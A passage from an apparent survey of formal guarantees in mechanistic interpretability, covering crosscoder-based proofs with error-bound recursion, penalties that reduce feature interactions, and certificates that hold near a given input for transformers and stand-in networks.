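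Gross and colleagues had to write their proof strategies by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs many layers from a single set of features. If the reconstruction at one layer is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, then at the next it is off by at most

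$$\varepsilon_l = K\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\tau,$$

where $K$ limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input and $\tau$ is the new error that the layer adds. Part of $\tau$ comes from treating each feature separately when the layer actually combines them. The interactions between features therefore enter the proof as an error term, and a proof can limit their total size without listing them.

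Under this recursion, the error bound can also grow quickly with depth. With $K=2$ and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the bound after 12 layers is about 41. In experiments on a small model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model.

Instead of listing the interactions, one can also train the crosscoder to reduce them. In the ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature at each neuron accounted for 30% of the total feature input. A penalty on the other features raised this to 60% while barely worsening reconstruction. With a penalty of suitable strength, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty makes the features easier to reason about separately, but it changes only the description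 of the model, not the model itself.

#### Guarantees near one input

A more modest target is a guarantee for all inputs close to a given one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a mechanism observed on one input and proves that it persists throughout a bounded neighborhood of that input. The certificates concern attention, such as which tokens a given head attends to most. The method scales to pretrained transformers by approximating the whole stack of layers with a single linear function at the original input.

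Ladner and Althoff do something similar for stand-in networks. They build a region that contains the internal states for an input's paraphrases, then use a verifier to calculate the largest gap between the model and the stand-in anywhere in that region. Training a GPT-2 autoencoder against this worst case, instead of on ordinary text alone, reduced the certified gap by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. They also had to build a separate region at each layer, because verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.
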